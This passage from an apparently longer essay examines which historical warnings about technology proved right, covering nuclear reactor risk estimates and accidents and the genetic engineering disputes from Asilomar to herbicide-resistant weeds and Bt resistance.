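People who give warnings can have financial interests too. Andrew Wakefield, who led the 1998 study of autism and the MMR vaccine, received more than £400,000 from lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers and did not disclose this in the study. Campaign groups need donations, which alarming claims can attract. Companies may also gain from warnings about products they no longer depend on, as du Pont did once it had substitutes for CFCs. Some critics accuse artificial intelligence companies of promoting warnings about their own product to make it seem powerful.

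Companies that dispute warnings about their own products are sometimes right. In 1977, when American officials proposed banning saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, a trade group for diet foods paid for newspaper advertisements ridiculing the evidence. It pointed out that a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose. Like the tobacco companies, the group disputed the causal link and mocked the officials. But researchers later found that the tumours came from a process that occurs in rats and not in people, and in 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected causes of cancer.

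## Nuclear power: official risk estimates, accidents and shifting opinion

Officials had to calculate the danger of nuclear power before they had any serious accidents to count. They could not measure the deaths from meltdowns by experiment, the way toxicologists could test saccharin on rats.

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive and still give off heat after the reactor shuts down, so pumps must keep water flowing over the fuel. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape.

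In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, much as Britain's agriculture ministry did with beef. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 AEC report that put the worst case at 3,400 deaths. Based on a poll of experts, the AEC thought the chance of such an accident was around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody knew. By 1965 reactors were larger, and an update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC kept the update from the public until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

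### How the 1975 study reached its estimate

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a serious accident was and how much harm it would do. The work took 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number.

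American commercial reactors of the kind Rasmussen studied had run for a combined total of only about 200 years, and none had melted down. His team therefore estimated the probability of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves failed and people made mistakes. They started with a fault such as a burst pipe and drew an "event tree", which branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. For each system they drew a "fault tree", which traces a failure back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it.

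Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two emergency pumps could then cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the core melts once in

1,000 × 100 × 100 = 10 million reactor-years.

But suppose that one time in 1,000 a mechanic has left the valves of both pumps shut. The chance that both pumps fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and a meltdown becomes eleven times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its probability is hard to estimate because records of how often single pumps break don't show how often both fail together.

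Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of thousands of accident sequences at two power stations and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that meant a 1-in-200 chance of a core melt each year. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody, because the building around the reactor and the soil beneath it would trap most of the radioactive material. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same chance they gave for a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American town.

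The meteorite comparison counted only people who died soon after an accident, so it made nuclear power look safer than the team's own calculations did. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team also forecast 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which would total about 5,000 over thirty years.

The estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was still unwelcome news for the industry, because it was 50 times the one-in-a-million figure many experts had assumed. Wellock says it surprised even Rasmussen. The team also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks regulators had worried about.

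### The critics and the official retreat

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, attacked the study from the start. When a draft came out in 1974, the group and the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, complained that the uncertainties had "dwindled and vanished" from summaries for the public, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC* (1974).

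In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists published its own forecast. *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (Brown, 1977) reports that the group expected more than 14,000 deaths from reactor accidents by 2000 if the country built nuclear plants on a large scale. The group also gave a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people, mostly through cancer. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the work, expected one to three major accidents by the end of the century. Douglas Cooper, a Harvard scientist who had advised the NRC, replied that Rasmussen's study, if anything, overstated the effects of an accident.

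The forecast of 14,000 deaths is hard to judge because far fewer reactors were built than the group had in mind. It envisaged as many as 1,000 by 2000, but the number peaked at 111. A steady rise from 63 reactors in 1977 to 1,000 in 2000 would have produced about 12,000 reactor-years of operation, whereas American reactors ran for little more than 2,000. Scaled down in proportion, the forecast would be about 2,400 deaths. Nobody has detected any deaths from radiation after an accident at an American commercial reactor, but that doesn't fully refute the forecast, because an average can include unlikely disasters. A 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths adds 1,000 to the average, even though the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

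In *The Nuclear Blowdown*, Friends of the Earth, another environmental group, repeated a more serious charge. It said internal documents proved that the AEC had skewed the study to reach a conclusion it had already chosen. Wellock's history partly supports this. AEC leaders hoped the study would "bury" the 1957 report, and James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly favoured nuclear power, added the comparison with everyday risks partly for public relations. But the study also estimated that meltdowns were 50 times more likely than experts had assumed, and a team that simply wrote what the AEC wanted is unlikely to have reported that.

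After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts with a range of views, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were thin and some of the statistics were wrong. They were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the danger as Rasmussen's team claimed. They said the summary, the only part most people read, described the rest of the study poorly.

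The NRC accepted these findings. Its chairman sent Congress a statement on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. The commission kept the study's method. The New York Times ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study" (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400*).

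### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. About half of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have stayed intact, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency supply alone.

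The building held, and the commission found that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped while millions of curies stayed inside. Any effect on the health of people nearby was too small to measure.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was not damaged because it was running at only 9 per cent of full power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned in a memo that at full power the core might well have been left without enough water to cover it. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

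### What one accident could show

American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. On Rasmussen's estimate, the expected number of core melts was

400 × 1/20,000 = 0.02

so the chance of having had at least one was about 2 per cent. The accident was therefore a good reason to doubt the estimate, but it was weak evidence of what the true rate was. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible with any rate between about one in 70 and one in 16,000. Rasmussen's team had also allowed for their probabilities being five times too low. At one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by 1979 was nearly 10 per cent, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. The 400 is a misleading number in any case, because people stopped to do the sum just after an accident.

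Official reviewers judged the study more favourably than this arithmetic would suggest. The President's Commission concluded from WASH-1400 that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" within 400 reactor-years. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, from the government's Los Alamos laboratory, also found the accident consistent with the study. The likely explanation is that the commission was considering accidents that begin with a small leak, and the Los Alamos scientists a small release of radioactive material, rather than a full core melt. Rasmussen's team had expected both much more often than a meltdown. For example, they had estimated that the smallest class of pipe break would occur about once per 1,000 reactor-years, which gives 0.4 in 400.

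The accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation. The team had not foreseen that operators would turn off cooling water the reactor needed, but they had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers and predicted that the containment building would usually contain the damage. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident's investigators called for more use of the method that the commission had just told its staff to treat with caution.

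### The worldwide record

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, over about 4,700 reactor-years (roughly 100 reactors running for 47 years). A rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, which a hasty reader might have inferred in 1979, would have led to about twelve more. The industry may have prevented some meltdowns by improving its training and control rooms after the accident.

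Two other accidents have melted the cores of large power reactors. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. The world's reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's estimate implies about one accident, but there have been three. If that estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent. The observed rate, roughly one accident per 7,000 reactor-years, is within his team's fivefold margin.

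This is only a rough test. Rasmussen's team studied American designs, which had a strong building around the reactor that Chernobyl lacked. But the total leaves out partial melting in some older reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

The more confident assurances were much less accurate. According to Wellock, an industry association maintained in the 1960s that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". At one meltdown per million reactor-years, 0.02 meltdowns would be expected by now. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, calculated that Rasmussen's figure was most likely 12 times too high, which would imply about 0.08. A serious accident did come sooner than officials and companies had led the public to expect, so the people who warned of this were right.

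Engineers had also given precise warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 1983, tests at a similar Soviet reactor in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. In 2008, the company that ran Fukushima calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. It had not acted on this when a tsunami of about that height hit the plant. Such warnings are easy to find in hindsight, but nobody has counted the equally worrying ones that were not followed by an accident.

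### How many people died

About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl explosion. Thousands of people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually treat, and 15 of them had died by 2005.

Estimates of the eventual number of deaths vary enormously:

- In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated up to 4,000 among the roughly 600,000 people who received the highest doses.
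- In 2006 researchers led by Elisabeth Cardis, of the World Health Organization's cancer agency, estimated 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.
- A report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide, and Greenpeace about 93,000.
- A 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues put the number at 985,000 by 2004.

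Most of the disagreement is about small doses. The usual assumption is that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, with about a 5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If a million people each receive 0.01 sieverts, a few years' worth of natural radiation, the expected number of deaths is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500

Perhaps 200,000 of the same people will die of cancer anyway, so no survey could find the extra 500. Greenpeace and the Greens object that the figure of 4,000 leaves out most of the people exposed. Some radiation scientists think such small doses may do no harm, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation declines to publish totals for them. Yablokov's number is much less credible. He and his colleagues blamed radiation for general differences in death rates between regions, although drinking, smoking and poverty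 also raised death rates in the former Soviet Union.

Nobody died of radiation sickness at Fukushima, but the Japanese government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as related to radiation. The United Nations' radiation committee does not expect a detectable rise in cancer among residents, while two Stanford researchers estimated 130 eventual cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. A few epidemiologists blame radiation for thyroid cancers found in local children, though most experts think mass screening revealed tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The disruption after the disaster did more damage than the radiation. Officials have linked it to more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes.

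These tolls are far below the worst predictions. Chernobyl killed about 30 people quickly, compared with 45,000 in the worst case of the AEC's 1965 update. The Union of Concerned Scientists' worst case was 100,000 deaths, most of them slow. That is most fairly compared with the range of 4,000 to 60,000 for Chernobyl, whose upper end is not so far below it, but the group gave its worst case only a 1 per cent chance. In 2000 its *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* still warned that an accident at an American plant could kill more people than the Nagasaki bomb. No accident can disprove a claim about what could happen, although the group rightly added that the probability matters just as much.

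### Compared with coal

Coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour through air pollution and mining accidents, according to the research website Our World in Data. A terawatt-hour would supply nearly 100,000 American homes for a year. Nuclear reactors have produced roughly 110,000 terawatt-hours. The table shows nuclear power's deaths per terawatt-hour under different estimates of the Chernobyl toll, with 2,300 deaths added for Fukushima.

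| Deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal compared with nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.06 | about 430 times as deadly |
| 60,000 | 0.6 | about 40 times as deadly |
| 985,000 | 9 | nearly 3 times as deadly |

The table leaves out uranium miners and other deaths outside the two accidents. The coal figure comes mainly from European power stations and also depends on models. Plants with good filters kill fewer people. Coal still comes out worse than nuclear power, even with Yablokov's implausible number.

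Warnings about the loss of land and money have proved more accurate than warnings about deaths. Rasmussen's team thought that the largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles and cause $14 billion of damage outside the plant, or about $65 billion in 2016 prices. They put the chance of the maximum damage at one in a billion per reactor-year. Two years after the Fukushima accident, evacuation orders still covered about 440 square miles. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and decontamination at about $120 billion. Three reactors failed at once at Fukushima, but the study had still plainly underestimated how much land people might have to leave and how much financial damage an accident could cause. Chernobyl also contaminated land far away, including the Cumbrian hill farms.

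### Dread and unfamiliarity

Risk comparisons with coal and meteorites have done little to change how people feel about nuclear power. The psychologist Paul Slovic helped to explain why in a study published in 1978 with Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues. People in Oregon rated 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether the danger was voluntary, new or likely to kill many people at once.

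Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the hazards. One, called "dread", is high when people feel that an accident would be uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other, unfamiliarity, is high for dangers that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored extremely high on both. In related research, people estimated that it caused the fewest deaths of any of the 30 hazards in an average year, but still ranked it as the riskiest because they were thinking of an exceptionally bad year.

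Slovic later argued that an accident also serves as a signal. A train crash that kills many people changes little, because everyone understands trains. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it cost the industry a great deal of money and suggested that experts did not fully understand their reactors. That conclusion was reasonable, given that Lewis's reviewers had reached a similar one a few months earlier.

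Kenton de Kirby and Ted Nordhaus review this research in *Nuclear Cognition*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power. They openly aim to help advocates of nuclear power persuade people. In one experiment they describe, participants chose a mix of energy sources to cut carbon emissions. Everyone saw figures for the risk of each source, but only some saw the sources' names. Those who saw the names chose 40 per cent less nuclear power. The difference seems to reflect prejudice, though participants who remembered earlier official estimates might also have doubted the risk figure.

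A recent repeat of the 1978 study found that people still dread nuclear power but now consider its dangers much more familiar. Dread alone therefore cannot explain the large swings in support over the past fifty years.

### Fifty years of American opinion

According to de Kirby and Nordhaus, surveys before 1977–78 consistently found 70 to 80 per cent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy. They also cite mid-1970s figures of 65 per cent for men and 46 per cent for women, which average about 55, so the wording of the question clearly mattered. Some surveys in the later 1980s found less than 40 per cent in favour.

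American support for nuclear power had recovered to about half by the early 1990s. It stood at 62 per cent in 2010, but in 2016 a majority was opposed. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that support was back up to 61 per cent by March 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found 59 per cent in favour of building more plants, up from 43 per cent in 2020.

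In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (March 2026), a record 46 per cent of respondents wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, although 53 per cent would oppose a plant in their own area. In *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (March 2026), Pew Research Center instead asked whether the government should encourage nuclear power.

Republicans favour nuclear power more than Democrats do. Gallup's 2026 poll suggests that the gap is narrowing, but the other polls do not.

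| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Trend in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use nuclear energy? (Gallup, 2025) | 74% | 46% | 28 points | Wider than in 2023 |
| Build more plants? (Pew, 2025) | 69% | 52% | 17 points | About the same as in 2020 |
| Put more emphasis on it? (Gallup, 2026) | 52% | 42% | 10 points | Narrower than in 2021 |
| Should government encourage it? (Pew, 2026) | 54% | 38% | 16 points | Wider than in 2022 |

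Support for nuclear power has clearly grown in both parties since about 2020, and the issue divides them less than other energy sources do. The gap between the parties is narrowing on some survey questions but not on others.

### Do people follow their leaders?

De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that public opinion shifted mainly because people followed elites. Most people rarely think about nuclear power and take their opinion from politicians, scientists and campaigners they identify with. In the 1960s and 1970s a few dissenting scientists linked reactors to corporate and military power. Press coverage became more critical, Congress and the courts got involved, and public support fell last. In their account, prominent people made the values that shape views of nuclear waste relevant to reactors too.

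There is good evidence that many people hold their opinions on nuclear power weakly. In one survey, nearly 20 per cent of those who said they opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more. Support had already fallen by 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not start the decline.

But the order of events doesn't prove that leaders caused the change. Some of the dissenting scientists had found real faults in the official case, and ordinary people could have been persuaded by learning of these. Energy prices also matter. De Kirby and Nordhaus themselves cite an analysis of nearly fifty years of polls in which worries about energy supply explained about as much of the variation in support as all three big accidents combined. From 2008 to 2018, support in both parties rose and fell together. If people were simply copying rival leaders who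 disagreed, the parties should have moved apart.

The recent rise in support fits the theory better. Donald Trump's administration and members of Congress from both parties now support expansion, and voters in both parties have become more favourable. Energy prices explain the rise less well, at least after 2022. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the cost and supply of energy fell from 47 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup, while support for nuclear power grew. Concern about the climate may also have helped, since 40 per cent of supporters told Pew their main reason was that nuclear power is clean or low-carbon.

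The largest divide in the polls is between men and women. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74 per cent of men but only 44 per cent of women wanted more nuclear plants, and men were more favourable in both parties. Republican men and women hear the same party leaders, so cues from those leaders cannot explain most of the difference between them.

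## Genetic engineering: which warnings came true

The scientists who invented genetic engineering gave the first public warning about it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and worried that the bacteria might escape and carry cancer genes into people. Berg was indignant, but he dropped that part of the plan.

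In 1972 Berg's team joined DNA from bacteria to the DNA of the virus, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier method, which also copied the new DNA inside *E. coli*. According to the history *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025), scientists kept calling Berg for the materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked about the dangers, he found that the callers hadn't considered them.

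### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA. They suspected that the experiments might be dangerous but had no evidence that they were. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recall that many scientists disliked the request but everyone complied.

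The pause lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* counts 155 participants, including 21 journalists. Nearly all the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions proportionate to the estimated danger. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory.

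Watson, who now regretted signing the letter, wanted no rules at all and complained that nobody could measure the risks. Lawyers at the meeting frightened the scientists by explaining who would be liable for an accident. One of them, Alexander Capron, said that scientists were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was "a social decision". Capron told NPR, in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), that although the meeting had been called to discuss the dangers, participants queued for the payphone to tell colleagues about exciting new results.

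### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. A speaker in a debate printed by The Harvard Crimson (1976) quoted their statement that the hazards "may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

The city of Cambridge was about to vote on the experiments, for which Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory. The city council held a hearing on the day the guidelines came out. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had already told reporters that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. In MIT's recording of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because ordinary people did not understand their abbreviations.

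The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by another three. It also appointed nine residents to study the question, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist but nobody who did this kind of research. The residents, who knew little biology at first, visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead under rules much like those of the NIH. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the residents' recommendations, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

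By 1978, Congress had considered 16 bills to control genetic engineering research but passed none. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution.

### False alarm, averted harm or sensible caution?

Scientists had learned a good deal by the time the rules changed. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding a little foreign DNA to K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, could not make it cause epidemics. To test one of the original fears, NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice. The mice did not become infected.

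The early safety record was less informative. In 1978 Berg drafted a second letter, never published, which pointed to more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. But if each study had carried a 1.2 per cent risk of causing harm, the chance that all 250 would be harmless was still

0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the record ruled out only risks larger than that. By 1995 Berg and his co-organiser Maxine Singer could cite "literally millions" of experiments without incident. Three million would rule out an average risk above about one in a million. Berg and Singer concluded that the people who had seen no danger had been right.

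The precautions probably weren't what prevented harm from ordinary experiments, because laboratories kept up their safety record after the NIH removed most of the restrictions. When a feared harm doesn't occur, there is usually no such comparison to show whether precautions prevented it. The fear that routine work with *E. coli* would start an epidemic was a false alarm, and the strictest early rules for it were needless regulation, though they lasted only a few years.

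Some experiments are dangerous, even if the average one is not. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a mouse virus, had accidentally made it deadly even to many vaccinated animals. The NIH still requires special approval for some of the work that Berg's group listed in 1974, including experiments with genes for the most potent toxins. The original letter asked for a delay while people found out more. For most of the work the delay lasted seven months, which seems a reasonable wait for the information.

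The participants never agreed about this. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it with the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. In 1977 Berg declined to say whether he would do it again, but he was later proud of Asilomar. David Baltimore, another organiser, thinks things would have been "a lot worse" without it.

Other critics object to who made the decisions. In *Molecular Politics*, a history, Susan Wright argues that the expert meetings reached agreement partly by narrowing the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that letting scientists regulate themselves won public acquiescence in the short run but has since produced distrust.

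The meeting also left out two important matters, biological weapons and money, as Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme to make biological weapons. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a scheme to get rich.

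### Are modified crops harmful to eat?

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops either survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and a few scientists warned that eating them might cause allergies, poisoning or diseases that develop more slowly. The companies selling the crops dismissed the idea. The US Food and Drug Administration had in effect dismissed it too, saying in 1992 that it knew of no meaningful difference between these foods and others. Memos released in a later lawsuit show that some of the agency's scientists had wanted more testing.

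The most thorough review is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2016. Its committee considered more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that modified foods were riskier to health than conventional ones. It also compared North America, where people had eaten modified foods for twenty years, with western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. It found no pattern in rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism or food allergy that suggested the foods were a cause. Such comparisons are crude and would miss a small effect, and the committee said that many of the animal studies were too small. But a large effect should have appeared by now, and none has, so the general warning that modified food is unsafe looks like a false alarm.

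A narrower warning, about allergies, was right. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into soya beans to improve them as animal feed. Researchers in Nebraska tested blood from nine people with Brazil nut allergy, and eight of the samples reacted to the new soya protein. The company abandoned the bean before selling any. This is a clear case of averted harm because the test showed what would have happened.

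The safety of glyphosate, a weedkiller that farmers spray on many modified crops, is a separate and unresolved question. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because employees of Monsanto, which made the weedkiller, appeared to have helped write the review without being credited.

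### Two disputed rat studies

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes contained a natural insecticide from snowdrops and were not on sale. The institute suspended Pusztai and did not renew his contract. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the data and judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. In 1999 *The Lancet* nevertheless published part of the work, a short paper by Pusztai and Stanley Ewen that reported changes in the rats' guts, based on six animals per group. The journal has not retracted the paper, but nobody has confirmed that the genetic modification caused the changes.

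In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats fed modified maize or the weedkiller Roundup for two years developed more tumours and died sooner. Photographs of the rats' huge tumours appeared around the world. The experiment had nine treated groups of ten females and one untreated group of ten, and the strain of rat often develops tumours anyway. Suppose that half of all such females do so whatever they eat. The chance that at least seven out of ten in a given group will have tumours is then 17 per cent, and the chance that this will happen in at least one of nine treated groups is

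1 − 0.83⁹ ≈ 0.81

so a frightening result was likely even if the maize was harmless.

The journal, *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, retracted the paper in 2013. It said it had found no fraud but that the results were inconclusive, which Séralini's supporters considered an improper reason to retract it. Another journal republished the paper in 2014. The European Union then paid for a larger two-year study of the same maize, which found no harm.

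### Gene flow to wild plants

Ecologists such as Norman Ellstrand at the University of California, Riverside, warned that pollen would carry the new genes from engineered crops into their wild relatives. Companies tended to reply that pollen would not travel far or that the genes would not help a wild plant.

In 2003 the garden company Scotts ran a trial in Oregon of creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass that it and Monsanto had made resistant to glyphosate. Government scientists set out ordinary bentgrass at various distances and found that pollen had carried the resistance gene into seeds up to 21 kilometres away. Descendants of the modified grass still grow wild in the state. A 2010 survey of roadsides in North Dakota found modified oilseed rape growing wild along much of the survey route.

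Critics correctly warned that engineered genes would spread to wild plants, but their warnings of ecological harm have so far been mostly wrong. The National Academies concluded in 2016 that genes had spread but that nobody had shown any resulting damage to the environment. Later research on wild cotton in Mexico suggests that acquired genes alter the plants' nectar and the insects they attract, which may turn out to matter.

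Escaped modified crops hurt farmers more than wild plants. In 2006 traces of an unapproved modified rice turned up in the American crop, and foreign buyers turned away, which cost growers money whether or not the rice made anyone ill. Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay growers up to $750 million.

### Weeds that resist herbicides

The warning that came true most clearly was that crops designed to survive weedkillers would increase farmers' dependence on the chemicals and help to produce resistant weeds. *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest*, by a group of American campaigners and scientists, made this argument in 1990. Monsanto's scientists disagreed, arguing in a 1997 article that weeds were unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate because the company had needed years of complicated work to make a resistant crop.

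Large weed populations help resistance evolve. If one weed in 100 million is resistant to a herbicide, and each year's spraying kills all but one in a thousand of the others, resistant plants will make up about one in 100,000 of the survivors after the first year and one in 100 after the second. After the third, they will outnumber the others ten to one. Resistance takes longer to spread in real fields because old seeds keep sprouting, but it still spreads if farmers rely on one chemical.

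Glyphosate-resistant horseweed appeared in modified soya fields in Delaware in 2000, and resistant Palmer amaranth, a far more damaging weed, had appeared in Georgia by 2005. Monsanto's scientists had considered how hard it would be to change the enzyme that glyphosate attacks. Palmer amaranth became resistant in a simpler way, by making dozens of extra copies of the enzyme's gene, so the usual dose no longer killed it. By 2026 scientists had recorded glyphosate resistance in about 60 weed species worldwide, although some evolved it in orchards and other places without modified crops.

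Seed companies responded with crops that survive additional weedkillers, including dicamba, which drifts easily. In 2017 a University of Missouri scientist estimated that dicamba had damaged 3.6 million acres of soya beans on American farms. The critics had foreseen this escalation too, but their warning went unheeded. How farmers used the crops is more to blame than genetic modification, since conventionally bred crops that tolerate weedkillers cause the same problem.

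### Insects that resist built-in toxins

Many modified crops make toxins from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium that organic farmers had long sprayed on their crops. Entomologists and organic growers warned that if whole fields produced the toxins all season, insects would soon become resistant. The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by requiring farmers to plant "refuges" of ordinary crops near the modified ones.

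A refuge works because resistance usually requires two copies of a rare gene, one from each parent. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant, only one insect in a million has two. On a farm with a million insects and a 5 per cent refuge, about one insect will survive on the modified crop, while 50,000 ordinary insects live in the refuge. The survivor will almost certainly mate with one of those, and their offspring, with one resistant copy each, will die if the crop makes enough toxin. Without the refuge, the rare survivors can mate only with each other, and all their offspring will be resistant.

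In 2023, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of evidence on pest resistance to genetically engineered crops. They examined 73 cases, each covering one pest, one toxin and one country. Resistance had made the crop noticeably less effective in 26 of them, up from 3 in 2005. Another 17 cases showed early signs of resistance, and the remaining 30 showed no loss of susceptibility.

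The warning about resistance was right, and the outcome depended on whether people acted on it. Farmers in Arizona planted refuges and later released sterile moths, and in 2018 the United States declared the pink bollworm eradicated from its cotton fields. Most Indian farmers did not plant refuges, and the same pest became resistant to both toxins in their cotton. The Environmental Protection Agency also only partly heeded the warning. In 2002 most of its scientific advisers wanted a 50 per cent refuge for maize that kills rootworms, but the agency accepted 20 per cent, and by 2009 resistant rootworms were damaging fields in Iowa.

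### Control of seed by a few firms

Pat Mooney, a Canadian campaigner, warned in *Seeds of the Earth* (1979) that chemical companies were buying up seed companies and would come to control what farmers could plant. The companies replied that farmers bought their seed by choice and could always buy something else.

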